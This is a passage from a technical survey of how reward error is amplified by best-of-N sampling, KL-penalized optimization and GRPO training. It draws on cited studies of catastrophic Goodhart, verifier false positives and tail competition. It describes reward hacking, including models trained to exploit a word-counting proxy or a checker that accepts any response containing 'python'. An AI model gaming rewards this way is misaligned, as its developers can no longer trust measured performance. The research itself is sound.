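For s = ½ and ε = 0.001, the minimum is 2.76 nats. A policy reaches this minimum by making every contaminated response about 500 times as probable and every ordinary one about half as probable, without changing the relative probabilities within either group.

Best-of-693 also produces a contaminated share of one half, but the formula log N − (N − 1)/N puts its divergence at 5.54 nats. (*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) compares this formula with the exact divergence, which can be much smaller when the model has few distinct responses.) Almost all of the extra 2.78 nats comes from batches without a contaminated response, where best-of-693 strongly favours the best ordinary responses. A training method that found the contaminated responses directly would not need this extra divergence.

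The same 2.76 nats corresponds to best-of-42, whose contaminated share is only 4.1%. Even at smaller budgets, with ε = 0.001, the inequality permits a share of up to 22% at 1 nat and 3.7% at 0.1 nat. Wahi points out that the distance a method can move from its starting policy does not determine its vulnerability, since it may move in a direction where the reward is accurate, or make a small change that lands on an exploit.

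Some exploits are so rare that a KL limit does exclude them. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, used an automated search to find text strings that a reward model overrated. The highest-scoring string had a probability of about e^−1340 under their base model. Producing it 1% of the time would take 13.35 nats and raise the average reward by only 0.026. Raising a response from base probability q to a share α of the output takes a divergence of roughly α ln(α/q), which grows only logarithmically as the response gets rarer. This is why the earlier once-in-a-million exploit needed only about 0.08 nats to reach the same 1% share.

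### Too much penalty, or too little

The policy that maximizes a KL-penalized objective multiplies each response's base probability by e^(U/τ) and rescales the results to sum to 1. Here U is the response's score and τ is the penalty per nat, which many papers write as β. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to explain why the policy is so sensitive to overrated responses, whose probability grows exponentially with their score.

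Suppose that ordinary scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and that every contaminated response has the score b. Before rescaling, the contaminated responses have total weight ε·e^(b/τ). The ordinary ones have (1 − ε)·e^(σ²/(2τ²)), because that is the average of e^(U/τ) over a normal distribution. The contaminated weight is larger when

b > τ ln((1 − ε)/ε) + σ²/(2τ)

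The right-hand side is large when τ is either large or very small. A large τ keeps the policy near the base policy, where contaminated responses are rare. With a very small τ, the policy puts most of its weight on ordinary responses that score even higher than b, which are rare but always possible under a normal distribution. The right-hand side is smallest at τ = σ/√(2 ln((1 − ε)/ε)), where it equals σ√(2 ln((1 − ε)/ε)). For ε = 0.001, contaminated responses therefore cannot become the majority at any penalty unless b exceeds 3.72σ.

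Take σ = 1, b = 5 and ε = 0.001, and again suppose that ordinary scores are correct and that a contaminated response has a true value of −5.

| Penalty τ | Contaminated share | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1% | 0.44 |
| 1 | 8.3% | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 75% | −3.24 |
| 0.2 | 99.6% | −4.96 |
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 9.99 |

Contaminated responses are in the majority when τ is between 0.12 and 0.60, and the policy does worse than the base policy when τ is between about 0.12 and 0.79. Lowering the penalty from 1 to 0.5 turns a modest gain into a large loss.

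The recovery at τ = 0.1 is unlikely in practice. It relies on ordinary responses ten standard deviations above the mean, which make up fewer than one in 10^23 of the base policy's outputs, and on a divergence of about 50 nats. Training would sample the contaminated responses long before these. Most rewards also have a maximum. If contaminated programs pass every test and sound programs rarely do, no ordinary score lies above b, and reducing the penalty makes the result steadily worse. The recovery also depends on the tail of the ordinary scores, so a heavier tail would change the calculation.

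### The influence of a single response

The influence function describes the same damage for a very small amount of contamination. Mix a tiny fraction t of one response y into the base policy, and let w be the density ratio that the KL-penalized policy gives it. After optimization, y has probability of about wt, and the other responses lose that much between them. If V̄ is the optimized policy's average true value, the average changes by wt(V(y) − V̄). Dividing by t gives

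influence = w × (V(y) − V̄)

The loss per unit of contamination is therefore the density ratio times the amount by which the response's true value falls below the optimized policy's mean. A response whose true value is no lower than that mean does no damage, however much the reward overrates it, and a very bad response does little damage if optimization makes it rare.

For best-of-N, a response that outscores all others has a density ratio of N, so the loss is N times the shortfall. The formula needs a small correction for lower-ranked responses, because adding a response to the base policy also changes the ranks of the others. The earlier derivation for the proxy reward had the same factor of N with the opposite sign.

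The density ratio depends heavily on a response's rank. Under best-of-100, it is 100 for a response at the very top, 37 at the 99th percentile and 0.6 at the 95th, so an exploit at the 95th percentile is less common after selection than before.

In the worked example with N = 100, the shortfall is 2.51 + 5 = 7.51, so each unit of contamination lowers true value by 100 × 7.51 = 751 units. Dividing the clean gain of 2.51 by 751 gives an estimated breakdown point of 0.33%, compared with the exact 0.41%. The general formula, Δ/(N(Δ + L)), never overstates the breakdown point, because the contaminated share is never more than Nε.

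The influence function averages over many batches, so it can hide how abruptly any one choice changes. *Swiss-Knife* (2026) proves that, for a fixed set of candidates, a scoring bias of just over half the gap between the two highest scores can change which candidate wins, so a very small bias is enough when the top two nearly tie.

### Verifiers that accept or reject

A verifier that only accepts or rejects behaves quite differently, because a wrong response that it accepts ties with the right ones instead of beating them. Suppose the developer draws responses until the verifier accepts one. Let a be the probability that a single draw is right and accepted. The probability that it is wrong and accepted is ε, so the contaminated share of the output is

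ε/(a + ε)

Drawing more responses does not change the share of accepted responses that are wrong. If the base policy is right half the time and the verifier accepts every right response and 10% of wrong ones, then a = 0.5, ε = 0.05 and 9.1% of accepted responses are wrong. The pessimistic formula for best-of-100 would give a contaminated share of 99.4%.

With a limit of N draws, the verifier may accept nothing. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the probability that the developer ends up with a right response:

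(a/(a + ε)) × (1 − (1 − a − ε)^N)

The first factor is the precision, which is the fraction of accepted responses that are right. The second is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one response. In the example, the probability of ending with a right response is 50% for one draw, 73% for two and 89% for five, and it cannot exceed the precision, 90.9%.

Agrawal and colleagues prove that false positives alone impose such a ceiling, whereas false negatives alone only slow the approach to 100%. When a verifier makes both errors, rejecting right responses also lowers the ceiling, because they make up a smaller share of the responses it accepts. If the verifier in the example also rejected 14% of right responses, the ceiling would fall from 90.9% to 89.6%.

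If a right response is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, this kind of selection tolerates a lot of contamination, because the precision exceeds the base policy's accuracy whenever the verifier accepts right responses more often than wrong ones. In the example, the breakdown point is ε = 50%, at which the verifier accepts everything. But the base policy may be a poor standard of comparison. If the model is right only 1% of the time and the false-positive rate is still 10%, resampling raises accuracy from 1% to 9%. A developer who could return nothing might prefer that to returning responses that are wrong about 91% of the time.

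### When to stop resampling

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied how many attempts to allow when a model writes programs. They drew 200 programs per task from each of several models on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. They used the original tests as the verifier and a much larger set of tests to judge whether a program was actually correct. A correct program scored 1, returning nothing scored 0, and a wrong program that passed the original tests received a penalty between 0 and 8. With a penalty of 4, the best limit was at most five attempts for all four of the Llama-3.1 and Code Llama models they plotted, even though the attempts themselves carried no penalty.

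Precision is fixed on any one task, but across a mixture of tasks it falls as attempts continue. The model solves easy tasks within a few attempts, which leaves mostly hard ones, where accepted programs are more often wrong. Stroebl and colleagues illustrate this with two kinds of task, using values estimated for Llama 3.1 8B. Easy tasks make up 58% of the total, and the model solves them on 87% of attempts, compared with 13% for hard tasks. The verifier accepts all correct programs and a quarter of incorrect ones.

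With these numbers, an accepted program is 5.1 times as likely to be right as wrong on the first attempt. The ratio falls to 1.4 on the second attempt, which happens only if the verifier rejected the first, and to 0.7 on the third. The developer should continue only while the ratio exceeds the harm from a wrong program divided by the benefit from a right one. The developer should therefore allow at most two attempts if the harm equals the benefit, one if it is twice the benefit, and none if it is ten times the benefit.

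The models in the experiment are now old, and the optimal limit on attempts varied between them. For the Code Llama models, the fraction of wrong programs rose more slowly with additional attempts, so the optimal limit was much higher when the cost was low. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference, but their argument about weak models does not depend on these details. If a strong model's accuracy on one attempt exceeds the fraction of a weak model's accepted programs that are correct, the weak model cannot match the strong one by resampling.

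The false-positive rate alone can rank models in the wrong order of reliability. Iyengar found that HumanEval's original tests accepted 1.5% of wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% from GPT-4o. Suppose the weak model is right 10% of the time and the strong one 90%. Then ε is 1.35% for the weak model and 3.1% for the strong one, but precision is 88% for the weak model and 97% for the strong one. The strong model's accepted programs are more reliable despite the higher contamination because it writes many more correct programs. For an accept-or-reject verifier, reliability depends on the ratio of ε to a.

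### Dividing a budget between drawing and checking

Iyengar's paper uses such calculations to decide how to allocate a fixed amount of computation to additional responses, different models or further checks. The method, called SPLIT, first measures how often the models and the verifier err on a small set of tasks with known answers. It then predicts the success of each possible plan and chooses the best. On tasks outside that set, versions of SPLIT came within 0.02 to 0.8 percentage points of the plan that turned out best. Each fixed rule that Iyengar tested, such as always using the strongest model, fell at least 2.5 points short of the best plan in at least one setting.

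Whether to use a verifier can depend on N, the number of attempts. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding agent fixed 32.5% of the bugs with one attempt at each. Submitting only the attempts that an AI verifier scored at least 0.5 lowered this to 25.1%, because the verifier rejected some correct patches and there was no second attempt to replace them. The best plan was to use no verifier for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two, and a stricter one for four or more.

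Repeated checks help only in some cases. Iyengar proves that, on a given task with many draws, a majority vote of several checks lowers precision exactly when it multiplies the acceptance rate of wrong responses by more than that of right ones. On MATH-500, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of eight AI judges. Going from one verdict to a majority of nine multiplied the acceptance rate by 1.05 for wrong answers and 1.03 for right ones, and the success rate barely changed. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, it multiplied the acceptance rate by 0.75 for wrong answers and 1.07 for right ones, and with 64 draws it raised the success rate by 4.8 points.

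Iyengar also covers verifiers that give each response a graded score, where the developer submits the highest-scoring response. As N grows, the probability that this response is right approaches the precision at the very top of the score range, rather than the average precision among accepted responses. The pessimistic formula for best-of-N is the case where this top precision is zero. On MATH-500, choosing the answer with the highest combined score from a set of judges and reward models was right 86–93% of the time, compared with about 81% for accept-or-reject selection by judges' verdicts. On GPQA, the same method was right only about 43% of the time, compared with 46–49% for selection by a single judge's verdict.

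## How the tails of the scores change the tolerance

The pessimistic formula for best-of-N assumes that contaminated responses outscore all ordinary ones, but an exploit can score well without being unbeatable. Suppose that every contaminated response has the score b, and that an ordinary response scores above b with probability q. A contaminated response then wins only if the batch contains one and no ordinary response beats it. The probability of this is about

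(1 − q)^N × (1 − (1 − ε)^N)

As N grows, the first factor falls and the second rises, so the contaminated share peaks and then declines. The height of the peak depends on how q compares with ε. The value of q depends on the tail of the ordinary scores, which is how quickly the probability that a score exceeds a given level falls as that level rises.

A tail is light if this probability falls at least as fast as some exponential function, and heavy if it falls more slowly than every exponential. The normal distribution has a light tail. A draw from it is more than five standard deviations above the mean once in 3.5 million draws, and more than ten above it about once in 10^23. Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom has a heavy tail. Scaled to the same standard deviation, it exceeds the five-deviation level once in 617 draws and the ten-deviation level once in 4,800.

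The table applies the formula to both distributions with ε = 0.001.

| Exploit's score (standard deviations above the mean) | Peak contaminated share, normal ordinary scores | Peak contaminated share, heavy-tailed ordinary scores |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 20% | 5% |
| 4 | 87% | 10% |
| 5 | 99.7% | 18% |

A heavy tail in the ordinary scores helps only if the high scores are accurate. If they are also errors, best-of-N avoids the exploit but picks another overrated response.

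### What a very high score consists of

Stronger optimization selects a winning score further out in the tail. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies variables that exceed x with a probability of roughly exp(−x^θ), where a smaller θ means a heavier tail. The largest of N draws grows like (log N)^(1/θ). Raising N from 100 to 10,000 multiplies the typical maximum by 1.4 for θ = 2, which resembles the normal distribution, and by 4 for θ = ½.

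A high proxy reward can come from true value or from error. Suppose the true value V is standard normal, and the error X is independent of V and has the same standard deviation. We can then calculate the average true value of responses with a given score.

| Proxy reward U | Average V if the error is normal | Average V if the error is heavy-tailed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.4 |
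| 20 | 10 | 0.2 |

When two normal variables add up to 10, the most likely split is 5 each, but if the error is heavy-tailed, it most likely contributes almost all of the total. Kwa and colleagues prove general versions of both cases for a policy that samples only responses scoring above a threshold. As the threshold rises, the average true value returns to the base policy's if the error's tail is heavy and sufficiently heavier than V's. The average true value grows without bound if the error's tail is lighter than any exponential and V has no upper limit.

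In simulations of best-of-N with up to 65,536 draws, the true value V had twice the standard deviation of the error. With normal error, the winner's true value kept rising as N grew. With Student's t or lognormal error, it peaked and then fell, with the peak at an N of roughly 100 to 1,000 in five of six cases. Results at small N would have given little warning of the fall, because most of the variation in scores came from true value.

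### Catastrophic Goodhart

Kwa's team uses "catastrophic Goodhart" for policies that achieve arbitrarily high proxy reward with no more true value than the base policy. The name comes from Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being good when it becomes a target. Their main theorem is that such policies exist at arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base policy if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the base policy.

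The construction starts with a high threshold t. The new policy gives the responses that score above t a total probability of c/t, where c is a constant, and leaves the relative probabilities on each side of the threshold unchanged. If the base policy's mean reward is zero, these responses add at least c to the mean, since each scores above t. The divergence is roughly (c/t) × ln(c/(tp)), where p is the base policy's probability of scoring above t. With a heavy tail, ln(1/p) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks to zero as t rises. With a normal tail, ln(1/p) grows like t²/2, so the divergence increases. The table shows the divergence for c = 1.

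| Threshold t (standard deviations) | Share of output above t | KL divergence, Student's t reward | KL divergence, normal reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.52 nats | 5 nats |
| 100 | 1% | 0.098 nats | 50 nats |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.014 nats | 500 nats |

All three policies in the Student's t column gain about 1.5 standard deviations of reward. If the share above the threshold t falls a little more slowly, like 1/t^0.8, the gain grows without limit as t rises. It is 6 standard deviations at t = 1,000, with a divergence of 0.063 nats, and 24 at t = 1,000,000, with a divergence of 0.0005 nats. True value does not grow with it, because Kwa and colleagues prove that the average of a light-tailed quantity must return to its base value as the divergence goes to zero.

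A KL limit therefore limits how often contaminated responses appear, as the data-processing inequality showed, but it does not by itself limit the average error. The average error is the contaminated share times the average size of a contaminated response's error, so it can be arbitrarily large if a single error can be. If V has a lower bound, the direct damage stays small, but the measured reward becomes useless as a guide because a large gain may be entirely error.

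Training may also sacrifice quality for higher reward. Kwa's team considers a policy with a fixed KL budget that can adjust the quality of its responses, how often it exploits the reward, and how extreme each exploit is. Once the average reward is very large, the policy gains more reward by giving up quality to make its exploits more extreme than by exploiting less often.

In a small experiment, the language model Pythia 1B was trained with an algorithm that adjusted the KL penalty to hold the divergence near 0.5. The true value was a reward model's score, and the proxy reward was that score plus a heavy-tailed error based on how often the word "the" appeared. Midway through training, the model wrote reasonable text that used "the" more than usual. Later, its responses contained the word a very large number of times, and the proxy reward passed one billion.

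The theorem shows that these policies exist, but a given training run may not find them. With a fixed penalty per nat of divergence, the authors think it more likely that reward and divergence both grow, in which case true value may grow too. Limiting the reward to a fixed range rules out the construction, but it can distort the objective. For example, clipping a stock-trading system's rewards would remove its incentive to pursue very large gains or avoid very large losses. Rewards in a fixed range can also still be contaminated, as the coding assistant's test scores are.

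### Light tails are not enough

The reassuring results for light-tailed error also require the error to be independent of true value. Kwa and colleagues prove that if both conditions hold and V has no upper limit, expected true value grows without bound as the KL penalty shrinks.

Selecting harder can stop raising true value even when the error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of true value. In a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, true value V is standard normal, and the error is normal with variance 4 when V lies between −1 and 1 and zero otherwise. Among responses that score at least 6, mediocre ones (V between −1 and 1) with large positive errors outnumber those whose true value is at least 6 by about 1.3 million to one. Kwa and colleagues state that the average true value of the top scorers tends to 0 as selection gets stricter. The limit should be 1, because mediocre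 responses with higher V need a smaller error to reach a high score, but more selection stops helping in either case.

Real rewards are unlikely to satisfy independence in any case, since a verifier's false positives occur only on wrong responses.

### Measuring the tails of reward models

In 2024, Kwa's team tested two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one built on Pythia 1.4B. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts generated by Llama 2 7B-chat. They compared the scores with normal and exponential distributions and applied the Hill estimator, which uses the largest values to estimate how heavy a tail is. Its estimates should stabilize if the tail is heavy. The Pythia model's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on generated text looked approximately normal. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous,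 with one outlier that might indicate a heavy tail.

We can learn little about rare contamination from samples of this size. If one text in 10,000 were badly overrated, a sample of 16,000 would include none of these texts 20% of the time. If the rate were one in 100,000, it would include none 85% of the time.

The team therefore also ran the automated search described earlier, but the best string it found was too improbable and scored too low for the construction to work. The paper reports a gain of 0.02571 from producing this string 1% of the time, but its printed calculation, 0.01 × (2.2377 − 0.3329), gives 0.0190. The larger figure would be right only if the base policy's average reward were −0.3329. Either gain is tiny for a divergence of 13.35 nats. If reward were normally distributed, the same divergence would let a policy sample exclusively from the top 1.6 responses in a million,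 which score about 4.9 standard deviations above the mean.

Later work suggests that the tail depends on the policy as well as the reward model. Zhang and colleagues report that open reward models usually look light-tailed on ordinary prompts. They then trained Qwen3-1.7B to attack a newer reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, by passing it token sequences directly, including ones that decode to nonsense. Under a KL penalty, the scores developed a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution. The attacked model's score kept rising, while a second reward model's score rose and then fell. This experiment doesn't directly test the catastrophic Goodhart theorem, which concerns the tail under the base policy, but it shows that a tail measured as light before training may become heavier during training.

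Another of their experiments separates the effect of the tail from that of the ranking. They raised the size of each score to the 6th, 8th or 10th power and kept its sign, which makes the tail heavier without changing the order of any two responses. Best-of-N depends only on that order, so it would choose exactly the same responses as before. But when they trained on the transformed rewards with a KL penalty, the score given by a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed. Rényi penalties, which punish large density ratios more severely, avoided the collapse.

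### A race between right and wrong answers

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton reported in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) that optimizing a learned reward first raised true reward and then lowered it. Under the theory of independent errors, true reward should have kept rising if reward models have light tails, as Kwa's tests suggested. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that error depends on true reward, but they say the reward models in the 2022 experiments may have had heavier-tailed errors than the open ones they tested.

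Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, show how dependence can produce a rise and fall even when all scores are normal. They study problems with definite answers, where best-of-N succeeds if the highest-scoring right answer beats the highest-scoring wrong one. If a fraction p of the model's answers are right, a batch contains about Np right answers and N(1 − p) wrong ones. The highest of n normal scores is roughly μ + σ√(2 ln n), where μ is the mean and σ the standard deviation. The means matter most when N is small, but the σ term keeps growing with N, so the group with the larger σ eventually has the highest score.

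Going from one draw to two raises accuracy exactly when a right answer outscores a wrong one more than half the time, which for normal scores means right answers have the higher mean. Combining the direction of this first change with the limit gives four phases.

| Group with the higher mean score | Group with the wider spread | Accuracy as N grows |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | Right answers | Rises towards 100% |
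| Wrong answers | Right answers | Falls, then recovers towards 100% |
| Right answers | Wrong answers | Rises, then falls towards 0% |
| Wrong answers | Wrong answers | Falls towards 0% |

Yano and colleagues identify the third phase with reward hacking. The classification also covers heavy-tailed scores, where best-of-N can keep improving as long as the scores of right answers have a heavier upper tail than those of wrong answers. Even in the good phases, best-of-N improves more slowly than it would with a perfect verifier. For normal scores, the failure rate falls as a power of N instead of exponentially.

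In the third phase, the two maxima meet at roughly

n* = exp((μ_right − μ_wrong)² / (2(σ_wrong − σ_right)²))

n* is extremely sensitive to the spread gap. With a mean gap of 1, n* is about 268,000 at a spread gap of 0.2, about 259 at 0.3, and 23 at 0.4.

The authors describe n* as the scale of the crossover rather than the best N, and the two can differ greatly. Suppose half the answers are right, their scores have mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and wrong answers' scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.3. Calculated directly, accuracy peaks at about 71% near N = 16. It is still 64% at n* ≈ 259 and drops below 50% only when N exceeds 3,000. The approximation √(2 ln n) overstates typical maxima at these sample sizes, and the formula also leaves out p. If only 10% of answers are right, accuracy never exceeds 23%, because at most 23% of the answers at any score are right.

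### Stopping without labels

Yano and colleagues turn the formula into a stopping rule that doesn't require knowing which answers are right. After at least 32 draws, a program fits a mixture of two normal distributions to the scores and treats the component with the higher mean as the scores of the right answers. It stops drawing if the other component has the wider spread and the number of draws has reached the estimated n*.

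They tested the rule on 2,878 problem-model pairs, with 10,000 stored answers for each. The problems came from mathematics and programming benchmarks, and some of the answers came from old models such as Pythia-12B. The table gives accuracy with a budget of 8,192 draws, first for the cases where reward hacking occurred and then for all cases.

| Reward model | Hacking cases: without stopping | Hacking cases: with stopping | All cases: without stopping | All cases: with stopping | Cost saved |
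|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork Qwen3-1.7B | 3.7% | 7.9% | 37.3% | 37.3% | 28% |
| Skywork Qwen3-4B | 17.9% | 20.0% | 37.5% | 37.6% | 21% |
| Skywork Qwen3-8B | 4.9% | 8.6% | 39.5% | 39.4% | 28% |
| Llama-3.1-8B RM-RB2 | 5.7% | 11.6% | 34.3% | 35.0% | 32% |

The rule saves computation while barely reducing overall accuracy, but it is a weak defence against reward hacking. In the hacking cases, it recovered only about a quarter to just under half of the accuracy lost since the peak. For the first Skywork model, accuracy in these cases had been 16% at 256 draws.

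In 71% of the cases the team analysed, right answers had the higher mean score and wrong answers the wider spread, so the theory predicts that accuracy will eventually collapse. But for all four reward models in the table, average accuracy over all cases was still rising at 8,192 draws. In many cases, the point where wrong answers overtake right ones may lie far beyond any practical number of draws. A wider spread also doesn't always mean more high scores. On GSM8K, a set of primary-school arithmetic problems, all six reward models in the study gave wrong answers a longer lower tail than upper tail, so part of the spread came from very low scores, which are never selected. Normal distributions often fit the scores poorly too. When the first Skywork model scored Pythia-12B's answers to competition problems, 45% of the score distributions for right answers and 23% of those for wrong answers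 passed a goodness-of-fit test for normality.

The rule could also stop too early when wrong answers have the higher mean score but right answers have the wider spread, because accuracy would later recover. Only 1.4% of cases were of this kind.

### Behaviour near zero false positives

Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) reach a related conclusion in *ROC-n-reroll* without assuming any particular distribution of scores. They analyse each question separately, drawing answers until the verifier scores one above a threshold. The verifier's ROC curve plots the fraction of right answers accepted against the fraction of wrong answers accepted at each threshold. Raising the threshold requires more draws and moves the verifier towards the corner of the curve where it accepts almost no answers.

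If the model is right with probability π and the curve leaves this corner with slope r, accuracy approaches

rπ / (rπ + 1 − π)

as the number of draws grows. The slope is the acceptance rate of right answers divided by that of wrong answers under the strictest thresholds. For π = ½, a slope of 100 gives 99% accuracy, a slope of 1 gives 50%, and a slope of 0.1 gives 9%. Accuracy reaches 100% if some threshold accepts right answers and no wrong ones. Best-of-N has the same limit, though it needs more computation to reach a given accuracy.

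With few draws, performance depends on the opposite corner of the ROC curve, where the verifier accepts nearly everything. The shape of the curve at one end hardly constrains its shape at the other. Dorner and colleagues prove that, whatever accuracies a developer has observed up to some budget, one verifier consistent with them reaches 100% accuracy as the budget grows and another falls to 0%. Even if the ROC curve is concave, so that stricter thresholds never reduce accuracy, the developer usually cannot tell from these observations whether accuracy will stop improving immediately or reach 100%. On one GSM8K question, accuracy with different verifiers rose together at first and then diverged widely.

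Suppose that two verifiers each accept 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones at their usual thresholds, and that the model is right half the time. With either verifier, 90% of the accepted answers are right. At a much stricter threshold, the first accepts 10% of right answers and 0.01% of wrong ones, so 99.9% of the answers it accepts are right. The second accepts 0.1% of right answers and 1% of wrong ones, so only 9% of the answers it accepts are right. The second verifier has an exploit at the top of its score range, but only 0.55% of the model's answers score that high, so a developer who audits 100 answers at random has a 58% chance of seeing none of them.

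Small trials can also be misleading for accept-or-reject verifiers. Iyengar proves that, with N draws, false positives lower the success rate by at most N times the average false-positive rate. If the average false-positive rate is 0.1%, the success rate in a trial with ten draws is at most one percentage point lower than with a verifier that never accepts a wrong answer.

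## How much reward error reinforcement learning tolerates

Best-of-N leaves the model unchanged, so a contamination rate measured on the base policy stays valid however many responses the developer draws. Reinforcement learning updates the model after every batch and draws the next batch from the updated model. An error that earns reward can therefore become more common as training proceeds, depending mainly on whether the model can learn to produce the error.

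### Group-relative policy optimization

A common way to train a language model against a verifier is group-relative policy optimization (GRPO). Each step has four parts:

1. The model writes a group of responses to the same prompt, for example eight programs.
2. The verifier gives each response a reward of 1 or 0.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the response's advantage.
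4. The algorithm adjusts the model's parameters so that responses with positive advantages become more probable and those with negative advantages less so.

If two of eight programs pass, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each passing program has an advantage of 1.73 and each failing one has an advantage of −0.58. A wrong program that passes gets the same advantage as a correct one. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. Many implementations add a KL penalty and clipping, which limits how far one update can change a response's probability.

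### The threshold for random errors

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what GRPO does when the verifier's errors are random, meaning that they depend only on whether a response is right. Let p be the probability that the model's response to a prompt is wrong. A right response earns a reward of 1 with probability 1 − FNR, where FNR is the false-negative rate, and a wrong one does so with probability FPR, the false-positive rate. GRPO subtracts the same average from both and divides both by the same standard deviation σ. On average, right responses therefore have a larger advantage than wrong ones by J/σ, where

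J = 1 − FPR − FNR

The update changes the log-odds of a wrong response in proportion to −p(1 − p) × J/σ. Converting log-odds back to a probability adds another factor of p(1 − p), so p changes at the rate

dp/dt = −η × (J/σ) × [p(1 − p)]²

where η is the learning rate. Every factor except J is positive. If J is above zero, the share of wrong responses shrinks towards zero. If J is below zero, it grows towards 100%, and at J = 0 it has no tendency to move. A model that never gets a prompt right stays at p = 1 whatever the verifier does, because there is nothing to reinforce.

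J is zero when the verifier accepts right and wrong responses at the same rate. Resampling until acceptance also stops helping at that point. The threshold contamination rate is ε = p(1 − FNR). If a model is right half the time and the verifier rejects 14% of right responses, training under random errors improves the model until ε reaches 43%.

Rad and colleagues summarize the result as "rate, not fate", meaning that random errors slow learning without changing where it ends. They estimate that J = 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps needed. This estimate is about right in the middle of training but too low near the end. In the equation's solution for error rates of 25% in each direction, reducing the share of wrong responses from 50% to 10% takes 2.4 times as long as with a perfect verifier, and reducing it to 1% takes 4.9 times as long.

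To test the theory, the team trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems for 1,410 steps, with no KL penalty. They randomly flipped the unit tests' verdicts and ran each setting five times. Before this training, the model solved 12.8% of a separate set of 594 problems on the first attempt.

| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
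| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

Training switches from helping to hurting where the theory predicts. With a false-positive rate of 70%, ε was about 61% at the start, and training still helped slightly. The runs were too short to show that noisy training eventually catches up.

The two settings with J = 0.3 ended 1.4 points apart, with false positives doing more damage. The standard deviation σ explains the gap better than late convergence does. When only 12.8% of responses are right, σ is 0.19 for the verifier that rejects most right programs and 0.44 for the one that accepts most wrong programs, so the equation gives the first verifier 2.3 times the initial speed. Rad and colleagues connect the gap to their results on late convergence, but those results would imply the opposite, since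 convergence is faster without false negatives.

### Penalties, budgets and other limits

A KL penalty pulls the model back towards the reference policy, and training settles where this pull balances the reward. Random errors weaken the reward's effect, so they lower the final accuracy however long training lasts. For example, suppose the reference policy answers a prompt correctly half the time, and training with this penalty and a perfect verifier would raise accuracy to 93%. With error rates of 25% in each direction, Rad's equation gives 82% instead. If J is negative, the penalty prevents a complete collapse, but the model still ends up worse than the reference.

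A fixed training budget has a similar effect, because the developer stops before the slower run catches up. Gupta and Joshi report that random flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points in the experiments of *Noise-corrected GRPO*, which used a fixed number of passes through the data, a KL penalty and no clipping. Restoring clipping recovered about 6 points in a short test, so part of the loss may come from the training setup.

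Reward error can also cause only a small loss in performance. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports a sweep in which the best unit-test score during training was 0.892 when both error rates were 5%, 0.869 when both were 30% and 0.781 when both were 50%. Using the best score from each run hides any later decline, and most settings had only one run.

J does not predict the outcome of training in every case. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of rewards were flipped, although J was 0.4. In another experiment, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 from entirely random rewards, for which J is zero. Researchers disagree about why. Proposed explanations include clipping that strengthens the model's existing tendencies and test problems that leaked into its training data.

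### Errors with a trigger

When errors are random, no feature of a wrong response makes acceptance more likely, so the model can't learn to exploit them. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared random errors with errors that depend on the response. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, where a program can check every answer exactly, and built faults into the checker. Training used DAPO, a variant of GRPO, for 500 steps of 256 responses each. In some runs, the faulty checker accepted any response that contained a chosen word.

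| Fault in the checker | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

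The figures are accuracy on new sums after training, and each row is a separate run. Qwen scored 85.6% after training with a sound checker and 0.6% after training with the "python" fault. Training with the fault also destroyed ability that the model had at the start. The untrained model got at least one right answer in 16 attempts on 86% of sums, and the "python" model did so on 4%.

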